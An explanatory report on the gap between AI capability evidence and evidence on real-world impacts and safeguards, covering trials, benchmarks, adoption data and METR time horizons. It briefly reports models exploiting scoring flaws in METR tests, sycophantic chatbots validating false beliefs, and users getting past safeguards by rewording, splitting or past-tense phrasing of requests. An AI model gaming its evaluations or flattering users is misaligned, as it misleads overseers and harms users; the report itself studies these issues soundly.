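# Why evidence on AI's impacts and safeguards lags behind its capabilities, and how to narrow the gap

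## What is known about AI's capabilities, impacts and safeguards

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code, answering medical questions or operating a web browser. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text, and the chatbots and software agents that companies build on them. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. These systems improve within months, but research on how they affect people's health, work and security takes longer, as does research on whether safeguards prevent harm.

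A capability is something a system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Researchers usually measure capabilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare systems. An impact is the difference AI makes to an outcome in the world, such as the number of patients who recover, compared with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because the same patient cannot both consult a chatbot and not consult it, so much of the work of measuring impact goes into estimating it. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or reduce harm from an AI system. Examples include training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and limiting who gets access.

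A randomised trial is the most dependable way to estimate what would have happened without an AI system. Researchers randomly assign people to a group that gets the system or a group that does not, then compare outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. The United Nations panel describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students learning mathematics in Türkiye. In practice sessions, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and students with a tutoring version that gave guided hints did 127% better. The harm appeared only in a later assessment, where students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutoring version reduced this negative effect.

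A confidence interval shows how precise a trial's estimate is. In a hypothetical trial, 500 patients use a medical chatbot and 500 do not, and 60% of the users end up with the right treatment, compared with 55% of the others. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.55 × 0.45/500), or about 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from roughly −1 to +11 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the trial does not establish whether the chatbot helps. With 5,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 3 to 7 points.

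### From capability to impact, and from safeguard tests to harm prevented

People often treat benchmark scores, which are evidence of capability, as evidence of impact. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes three ways this goes wrong. In "proxy displacement", evaluators treat a convenient metric as a measure of something complex without showing that it is one, such as using exam answers to measure clinical judgement. "Temporal collapse" means mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting ability, as readers could easily do with the practice scores in Türkiye. In "distributional concealment", an aggregate score hides variation.

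General-purpose AI is harder to evaluate than a system with one job. Evaluators of a program that reads retinal scans know its inputs and purpose, so they can test it on that task. With a general-purpose model, they test broad capabilities and infer how it will perform on specific real tasks, but *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes the relation between the two as often tenuous.

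A good benchmark score does not rule out unsafe answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over 300,000 real medical interactions, which found that models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. The study does not show how many patients were harmed. The report also cites an experiment in which language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models.

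Test results alone don't show how much harm a safeguard prevents. Efficacy is how well a safeguard works under test conditions, and effectiveness is how much harm it prevents in ordinary use. Suppose a filter blocks 95 of 100 test requests for help with fraud. To estimate how many frauds it prevents, one would need to know whether real fraudsters write requests like those in the test, how many rephrase after a refusal, how many switch to another model, and how many would have failed anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get past safeguards by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. In one study, putting the request in the past tense was enough. Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. These findings are about efficacy. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on effectiveness across the many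 real uses of AI systems as limited, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

### Following a medical model from test score to patient

The United Nations panel describes five stages through which AI reaches the world: technology, access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. The panel developed this sequence for economics, but it also applies to health. For example, a model might correctly answer 90% of the questions on a medical benchmark.

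That score is evidence about the technology link. Testers would also have to check that the model had not memorised the questions from its training data, and test it on the incomplete descriptions that patients give, in the languages they speak. An English-language score would not reveal errors in other languages. The panel's report gives examples from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

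Access means that people could use the model. It can be measured as the share of clinics and patients with a connection, a device and a version in their own language. A quarter of the world's population is offline. Adoption starts when people use the model in their decisions. To measure it, researchers would need to know the share of consultations in which a doctor or patient uses the model, what they ask, and how often they follow its advice, especially when the advice is wrong. A count of registered accounts would not provide this information. Hospital records would not be enough either, because about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly touches on health or wellness, and many of those presumably take place at home.

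AI use spreads unevenly across hospitals, regions and countries, and researchers would have to track this diffusion over time by place, income and language. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A trial of a model in a well-equipped teaching hospital may therefore represent only a small share of the patients it is eventually used for.

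The last link in the chain is outcomes, such as correct treatments, complications and deaths, compared with what would have happened without AI. Evidence about earlier links is easily mistaken for evidence about outcomes, and the United Nations panel's own health examples come from several different links. An AI assistant in one national health app reached 93% diagnostic accuracy in sorting patients, against 85% for a foreign product. That result describes the technology rather than its effect on patients, even though the app is in use. In Rwanda, health workers responded positively to a clinical support tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, which is evidence about adoption. Later studies in Kenya provide evidence about outcomes, which improved with similar support in English. A programme in India also improved outcomes. It used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy,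 an eye disease, and saved thousands from preventable blindness, working with an existing care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment.

Losses along the chain multiply. Suppose a model raises the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points when doctors consult it, half of all clinics have access, 40% of the doctors there use it, and they do so in 30% of their cases. Across all cases, the gain is 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 percentage points. A better model that added 12 points would increase the gain to 0.72, while doctors consulting the old model twice as often would increase it to 1.2. This calculation assumes that clinics are alike and that the benefit is the same everywhere, which the Indian programme gives reason to doubt.

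### "Evidence dilemma" and "evaluation gap"

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the work of 96 experts, described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a risk may arrive before society is prepared for it. As an example of how quickly a risk can arrive, the report cited students cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Governments initiated the report series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom.

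*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adopted the phrase, with attribution, in June 2025, and the UN panel used it in July 2026. These uses are less independent than they may seem. The California report builds directly on the safety report. The UN panel cites the safety report's 2026 edition when it describes the dilemma, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, also co-chairs the panel.

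The meaning of "evaluation gap" has broadened. In January 2025, Bengio used the term only for safety testing, where a model could pass the existing risk evaluations and still be unsafe. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues used it for any failure of pre-release tests to predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The wider sense is better for judging evidence, since a test can overstate a product's usefulness as easily as it can miss a danger. Between those dates, *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) described a similar disconnect between benchmarking and assessment in real settings, and proposed that evaluators use data from deployed systems to design pre-release tests. The evaluation gap also contributes to the evidence dilemma, because policymakers would have less need to wait for harm to occur if pre-release tests predicted it well.

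### What the UN panel can and cannot conclude

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and confined its work to non-military matters. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, as the United Nations (2026) announced when it released the preliminary one. That preliminary report documents steep gains in capability up to the middle of 2026:

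| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier top score | Later top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions at PhD level | 36% (2023) | about 95% (2026) |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | Advanced mathematics | 19% (January 2025) | 88% (2026) |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known software flaws in real code | 22.6% (a year earlier) | 83.1% (2026) |

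The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has also been doubling every four to seven months, by one study's measure. All of these figures describe the technology link, while most of the questions the United Nations panel cannot yet answer confidently concern later links.

The panel does not know whether savings on single tasks will add up to productivity gains for whole economies. Conservative forecasts are that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Others are that it will raise gross domestic product by 5 to 7% over the same period, and in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold. The forecasters make different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work. Current data also measure cost savings on existing tasks better than they measure new goods and services.

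The labour-market evidence appears to conflict. Employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be so, but the US figure covers only one age group in particular occupations, and employment could fall there while changing little overall.

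The panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but says that the size of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic are poorly understood. Companies have had to decide on safeguards despite this uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

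Governance instruments, from binding laws to voluntary codes, have multiplied without much evidence that they work. The United Nations panel counts more than 40 types and finds that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some have no means of measurement, and others record only inputs. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, but outsiders have so far done little to assess whether the companies follow them.

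AI's effects on individuals and society are the least settled of these subjects. Researchers have engagement figures, documented harms and case studies, which the panel calls snapshots. They lack a record of how effects build up over years, and they do not understand well how millions of private chatbot conversations might change civic participation or people's shared sense of what is true.

### Where the evidence is already strong

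Some harms from AI are known to occur. In January 2025 Bengio listed scams, non-consensual intimate imagery, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations as well established. A year later Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence on AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities to be robust. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Such counts do not measure prevalence, the share of people or conversations affected in a stated period. Systematic data on prevalence and severity are still scarce for most harms.

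Some benefits are well documented too. The AI system AlphaFold has predicted over 200 million protein structures, which more than 3 million researchers use. Studies of well-defined writing, coding and consulting tasks have found gains in speed and quality. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they started using advanced models for this work. The Mozilla figures measure practical work rather than test performance, but they don't show how many attacks the fixes prevented.

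The United Nations panel finds the most consistent benefits where the task is narrow and the surrounding institutions work, as in the Indian eye clinics. It warns that the evidence comes mainly from high-income countries and English-language use, and that economic studies tend to cover large firms and formal jobs. Findings that are reliable there may not hold where two thirds of the world's workers live.

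## Why evidence on impacts arrives late

Evidence about an impact can be missing because nobody has measured an existing effect, or because the effect has not happened yet. Better measurement helps in the first case but does little in the second, so it is worth finding out which applies before deciding what to do.

### The length of a rigorous study

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, shows how long a careful study takes even when most things go well. It compared the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with one in which AI software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the riskiest tenth or so, and one radiologist read the rest. The software has a single task, so it was easier to study than a chatbot.

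The dates below come mainly from the trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), from the trial database Syfrah (2021), and from HealthDay (2026), which reported the full results.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Design and approval | Ethics case number from 2020; registration on 6 April 2021 | More than three months |
| Recruitment | 12 April 2021 to 7 December 2022 | 20 months |
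| Follow-up of the last women to join | To 7 December 2024 | 24 months |
| Analysis, review and publication | To 31 January 2026 | 14 months |

The trial's full results came out 58 months after the first woman joined, even though recruitment was quick for a study of about 106,000 people. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the ethics authority waived written consent, women could opt out when they came for screening, and the hospital's image archive automatically assigned each examination to a group. Researchers who had to find and persuade each participant would probably need much longer.

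Follow-up took the most time, and more money would not have shortened it. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Most women in the Swedish programme return after one and a half to two years, so the researchers had to wait about that long for the cancers to appear.

Earlier outcomes were available but harder to interpret. Among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported screening found 244 cancers and standard reading found 203, while the number of readings fell by 44.3%. However, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some such cancers never cause harm. If the extra detections mattered, fewer cancers should appear between screenings, and only follow-up could show whether that happened.

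This kind of delay is easy to recognise because a registry lists the study's start and expected end dates. It is also the most reassuring kind, because an answer is coming.

### Rare outcomes

The Swedish trial had to be large because interval cancers are rare. HealthDay reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without.

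The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.2. The observed ratio was 0.88. With counts of 82 and 93, the standard error of the log ratio is about √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.15, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval lies below 1.2, so the trial met its standard. It also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. With half as many women and the same rates, the interval would have run from about 0.58 to 1.34, and five years of work would not have shown whether the AI procedure met the standard.

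Many of the worst suspected harms of general-purpose AI are probably rare, so trials can easily miss them. The United Nations panel reports that sycophantic chatbots, which reinforce what users already believe, have been linked to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. If a chatbot caused such a crisis in one user in 100,000 each month, a one-month trial with 10,000 users would have about a 10% chance of including even one case, and nobody could tell that case from a crisis that would have happened anyway. Among a billion users, the same rate would produce 10,000 cases a month.

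When this problem occurs, case reports accumulate with no figure for how many people were exposed. Existing records can help, since searching a health registry costs less than recruiting a million people, but they bring their own delays. Lång and colleagues linked their data to a regional cancer registry, found that it was not up to date, and had to check the patient records of every woman the radiologists had called back.

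### How far AI moves during a study

According to the United Nations panel, the length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human programmer, doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 6 (2^(18/7)) to 23 (2^(18/4)) over an 18-month study. If the system in the study could complete one-hour tasks, the leading systems at publication could complete tasks of about 6 to 23 hours.

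For a six-month study, the factor is much smaller, at 1.8 to 2.8. Over the 58 months of the Swedish trial, the same formula gives a factor of about 300 to 23,000, which mainly shows the risk of extending the trend that far. Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. As a rough check, that is more than a threefold increase, close to the 3.3 that a seven-month doubling time implies.

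The calculation covers certain software tasks, and other properties of AI systems have changed more slowly. In a July 2026 talk, published in his newsletter AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reported that the accuracy of models released over roughly two years rose dramatically, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task. A study that found agents too unreliable for unsupervised work would therefore stay accurate for longer than one that found them unable to do the work at all.

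How quickly a result goes out of date depends on what caused it. A newer model may fix the problem if patients received bad advice because the old one lacked medical knowledge. But if students in Türkiye learned less because they let a chatbot do their thinking, a better chatbot could make the problem worse. Researchers can prepare for this by recording the exact version they studied and by collecting evidence on why the effect occurred as well as how large it was. The Swedish result, for example, concerns version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara. A hospital buying a later version has to argue that the result carries over, which is fairly easy because the task is the same.

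### Who holds the data, and who pays to collect more

Evidence can also arrive late because researchers cannot get the data. Social Finance (2026) reviewed quantitative research on AI and economic inequality and found that it relies mainly on official records, private companies' data and experiments. The private data include payroll records and AI companies' usage records. The companies decide who sees them, and the United Nations panel notes that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A common sign of this problem is that outsiders cannot reproduce a company's findings. Disclosure rules could help, but not with open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. No company has central records of how people use those copies, so researchers have to survey the users instead.

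Some data do not exist because nobody had a reason to collect them. Imagine that a writing assistant costs a country's teachers $50 million a year in extra time checking homework, and that a $2 million study would establish this. The study would be worth its price to the country. But the company that sells the assistant does not pay for that time, and the finding could only hurt its sales. A school that loses $5,000 a year has too little at stake to fund the study itself.

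The same company has good reason to measure how much time its customers save, so published evidence can overrepresent benefits even if every study is honest. Readers can look for missing evidence by asking who a suspected harm affects and whether those people could afford to study it. Public or charitable money is the usual remedy. For example, the Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for the mammography trial.

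Governments often can't do this work themselves. According to the United Nations panel, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Measurement of AI's wider effects is also fragmented, according to *Reality Check* (2025), because no shared infrastructure connects machine-learning benchmarks of what a system can do with other fields' research on people and organisations.

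Well-staffed agencies have trouble keeping up too. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". Nathan Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, points out that this is hard to answer for a firm that uses AI only to automate customer service. Under the old question, the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025, the bureau began asking about use in any business function, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes. The share from December to May was 17% to 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Much of that jump probably comes from the wording. The new question is better, but the change makes it hard to measure growth between the two periods. When an agency has to change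 a question, it can ask a sample of firms both versions for a few months and use the overlap to connect the series.

### Evidence from a few places

After a study in one country, people elsewhere may still have to wait for evidence that applies to them. The degree to which a result holds for people, tasks, systems and settings other than those studied is called external validity. The Swedish trial took place at four sites in the south-west of the country, with one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists in a single unit. It compared AI with double reading, which European guidelines recommend. A country where one radiologist reads each mammogram would need a comparison with single reading.

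General-purpose AI raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because people speak more than 7,000 languages and models are more likely to give unsafe answers in those with little digital text. Safeguards may also miss local forms of misuse. The United Nations panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money platforms and local languages.

A study's results may not hold outside the sites and languages it lists. Repeating every trial in every country would take decades, but researchers can often save time by testing only what is most likely to differ between countries. If a medical chatbot has already helped patients in one country, a team in another could first check its translations and whether patients can get the treatment it recommends. A full trial is needed only if those checks leave serious doubt.

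### Effects that take years to appear

Some effects of a technology appear long after it is introduced. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the dynamo, the electric generator, to explain why a powerful invention might do little for productivity at first. Narayanan used the same history in the July talk. Factory owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric one but kept the gears and belts that carried power through the building, which brought little benefit. The large gains came when they put electric power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, a change that took about 40 years. Even a flawless study of electrified factories in the early years could have found almost no benefit.

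The productivity J-curve, described by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, adds a measurement problem. A firm with 100 employees and an output of $10 million a year might assign five of them to redesign its work around AI for a year. If output drops to $9.5 million while hours worked stay the same, measured productivity falls by 5%. The new way of working may be worth more than the lost $500,000, but statisticians mostly do not count it as output. The next year, the five return to their jobs and output reaches $10.8 million, 8% above the starting point. The statistics understate the firm's performance in the first year and overstate its productivity growth in the second, because part of the gain is a return on the uncounted investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

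Early figures alone cannot confirm the J-curve explanation, because a technology that will never pay off can produce the same figures. To test it, researchers need to record what firms spend on retraining and reorganisation, then see whether the firms that spent most improve a few years later.

Current data can't yet settle this. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, yet 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. This looks more like a flat line than a dip, although executives might not notice a small dip. Their forecasts are not evidence that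 a rise will follow.

### "AI as normal technology"

In April 2025, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist at Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It puts the technology in the same class as electricity and the internet, and argues that AI's economic and social effects will take decades because adoption is slow. Developers improve a model's capabilities, companies build products on it, people begin to use the products, and finally organisations, professions and laws adapt. Each stage can go only so fast, and the last is the slowest. In the July talk, Narayanan said that this last stage had not really begun even in software engineering, where coding agents had spread early. If he and Kapoor are right, researchers have not found some of the expected effects because those effects have not happened yet.

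They also argue that much of the evidence commonly given for fast adoption shows access to AI rather than use of it. In September 2025 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, pointed to ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after the models' release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In one survey, most doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen from 11% to 12% in a year.

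More recent figures on adoption are mixed. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Their figure of at least 700 million weekly users in February 2026 was out of date by July, when the United Nations panel reported a higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 41% of Americans used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of that year.

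Part of that gap comes from counting a small shop and a large corporation as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) also finds that 18% of US firms use AI, but the figure is 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Some of the rest may come from employees who use chatbots on their own initiative. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms this is early use, and it does not change the organisation.

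Measures of how deeply people use AI fit their account better. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cites a tracker by the economist Alex Bick and colleagues, which found that 12.1% of working-age American adults used generative AI every day at work in August 2024 and 12.6% did a year later. Those figures predate the capability gains of 2026, but a newer survey also suggests that deep use is limited. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These alumni probably adopt new tools sooner than other owners do. If even they have mostly not reorganised their businesses, the average firm probably hasn't either.

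In Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AI progress as a very fast exponential, but suggests that even if development stopped today, AI's economic impact could be much greater than it is now. He attributes the shortfall to friction inside companies, uncertain regulation and institutional inertia.

Slow diffusion explains the weak evidence on productivity well, but it is a weaker explanation for harms that don't require organisations to change how they work. A fraudster can start using a voice-cloning tool in an afternoon, and student cheating became widespread within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that AI companions and the harmful effects of sycophantic chatbots surprised most observers. So many people already talk to these systems that, if there is little evidence on how this affects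 them, the reason is more likely that few researchers have been able to measure the effects than that diffusion is slow.

In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They now put more weight on evidence, and announce a research organisation called STABL. They do not regard the limits as fixed, and want to know, for example, whether drug testing could be faster if clinical trials hold back new medicines. They also plan to measure specific benefits and harms, as well as progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Measuring that progress matters for their theory because Narayanan said in July that it holds unless some discontinuity of that kind occurs.

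### What can shorten the delay

Even where only time will reveal an effect, researchers need to record how people and firms are doing now, before AI has much effect on them, because a baseline is very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

| Cause of delay | Yields to | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slow recruitment and analysis | Money, design | More sites, automatic assignment to groups, planned interim results |
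| Long follow-up | Time only | Early outcomes can guide decisions in the meantime |
| Models replaced during the study | Design | Recording versions, studying causes, repeating a short test on new models |
| Rare harms | Money, access | Larger samples and links to existing health or crime records |
| Data held by companies | Access | Disclosure rules and secure access; user surveys for open-weight models |
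| Costs that fall on others | Money | Public or charitable funding for independent studies |
| Too few technical staff in government | Money, then time | Better pay and secondments, though training takes years |
| Changed survey questions | Design | Asking the old and new questions side by side for a while |
| Evidence from few countries and languages | Money, design | Local checks of the steps most likely to differ |
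| Slow adoption and reorganisation | Time only | Tracking how deeply firms use AI and what they spend on adapting |
| Effects that build up over years | Time only | Baselines now, then repeated surveys of the same people |

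## Using test scores to predict performance at real work

Capability tests take days or weeks rather than years, so they usually supply the first evidence about a new model. How well the scores predict real work depends on how closely the test resembles that work and how the test was run. Suppose a software team wants an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) to take over bug fixes in its payment system, and has read that a new model solves 80% of the problems in a coding benchmark.

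### Comparing the test with the real task

The team should first write down the real task precisely enough that someone could check whether the agent had done it. "Fix bugs" is too vague, but "turn a customer's complaint into a fix that our lead engineer accepts unchanged and that never charges anyone twice" is specific enough to compare with a benchmark.

Coding benchmarks usually grade an answer by running automatic tests on the code, as SWE-bench Verified does for a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Notes* that the people who maintain such projects would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests. If the same were true of the payment team, a score of 80% would mean acceptable fixes for about 40% of bugs. The agents might have done better with feedback from a person, so the share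 could be higher than 40%.

Other differences are easier to see side by side. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways in which its test tasks differ from real ones, and emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* summarises 16 factors that METR groups under "messiness". Several of them apply to the payment team:

| Feature | Typical test task | The team's bug fixes |
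|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Clear and complete | Often a vague complaint |
| Grading | Automatic | An engineer's judgement |
| Other people | None | Customers and colleagues to consult |
| Mistakes | Cost little | May take money from a customer |
| Resources | Few limits | Shared systems that others need |
| Cause and effect | Only the agent changes anything | Colleagues change the code at the same time |

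These differences matter because messiness hinders AI more than it hinders people. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found much lower performance on less structured tasks. Rapid progress on tidy tasks also may not carry over to messy ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

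A mismatch can also make a score too pessimistic. If most of the team's bugs are spelling mistakes on web pages, a benchmark of difficult bugs will understate how many the agent can fix for the team.

### Checking for leaked answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a test's questions or answers, so the model's score partly reflects memory. The risk is highest when the test was public before the model's training ended. Keeping most of a test private reduces this risk. For example, the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, has 10 public example projects and a separate main set of 230, according to Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*.

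Testers can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. Suppose a model gets 90% of 200 published questions right but only 75% of 200 new ones. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 22, so chance probably didn't cause it. But the new questions might be harder. To find out, the testers can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the test was published. If the older model does equally well on both, contamination is the more likely explanation.

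An agent with internet access can also find published answers during the test, so testers need to read the logs of what it looked up. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, note that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that do not carry over well to real applications. Such a model could do well even on new questions in the familiar format and still do badly at real work.

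### FrontierMath and tests that run out of room

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, became saturated in 14 months. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the benchmark in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no AI system had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and says the model has reached the limit of what the test can measure.

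The score is still good evidence that the model can solve problems of this kind. But a far better mathematician could score only 2.4 points higher, so the test can no longer show how quickly models are improving or how far their ability extends. Even before a test saturates, equal gains in score need not reflect equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that, across AI measurement, a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

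Harder questions leave more room for scores to rise, but experts must spend time writing and checking them. Epoch maintains a set of open mathematical problems. Nobody has solved these problems, so their answers can't leak, but a model's failure to solve one also reveals little.

### METR's November 2026 update

The doubling times for task length in earlier sections come from METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long each task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

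Readers often misunderstand a model's 50% horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Suppose the horizon is eight hours and the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. The odds are then 1 to 1 at eight hours, 2 to 1 at four hours, and 4 to 1, or 80%, at two hours. The model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. This 99% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to a team that handles other people's money.

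On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research and development, and concluded that these abilities are growing fast and have become harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's collection. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would make it about ten times as long after a year.

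The results were worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none clearly useful. It also reports that models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both skills matter in research, where someone has to decide which experiment is worth running and whether its result is convincing.

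Measurement had been getting harder all year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. Only five would take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If a model completes three of those five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) points out that by early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

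With so few hard tasks, choices in scoring and analysis that once made little difference start to affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, while older models' estimates changed less. Cheating, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, can change the estimates much more. Metavert reports time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

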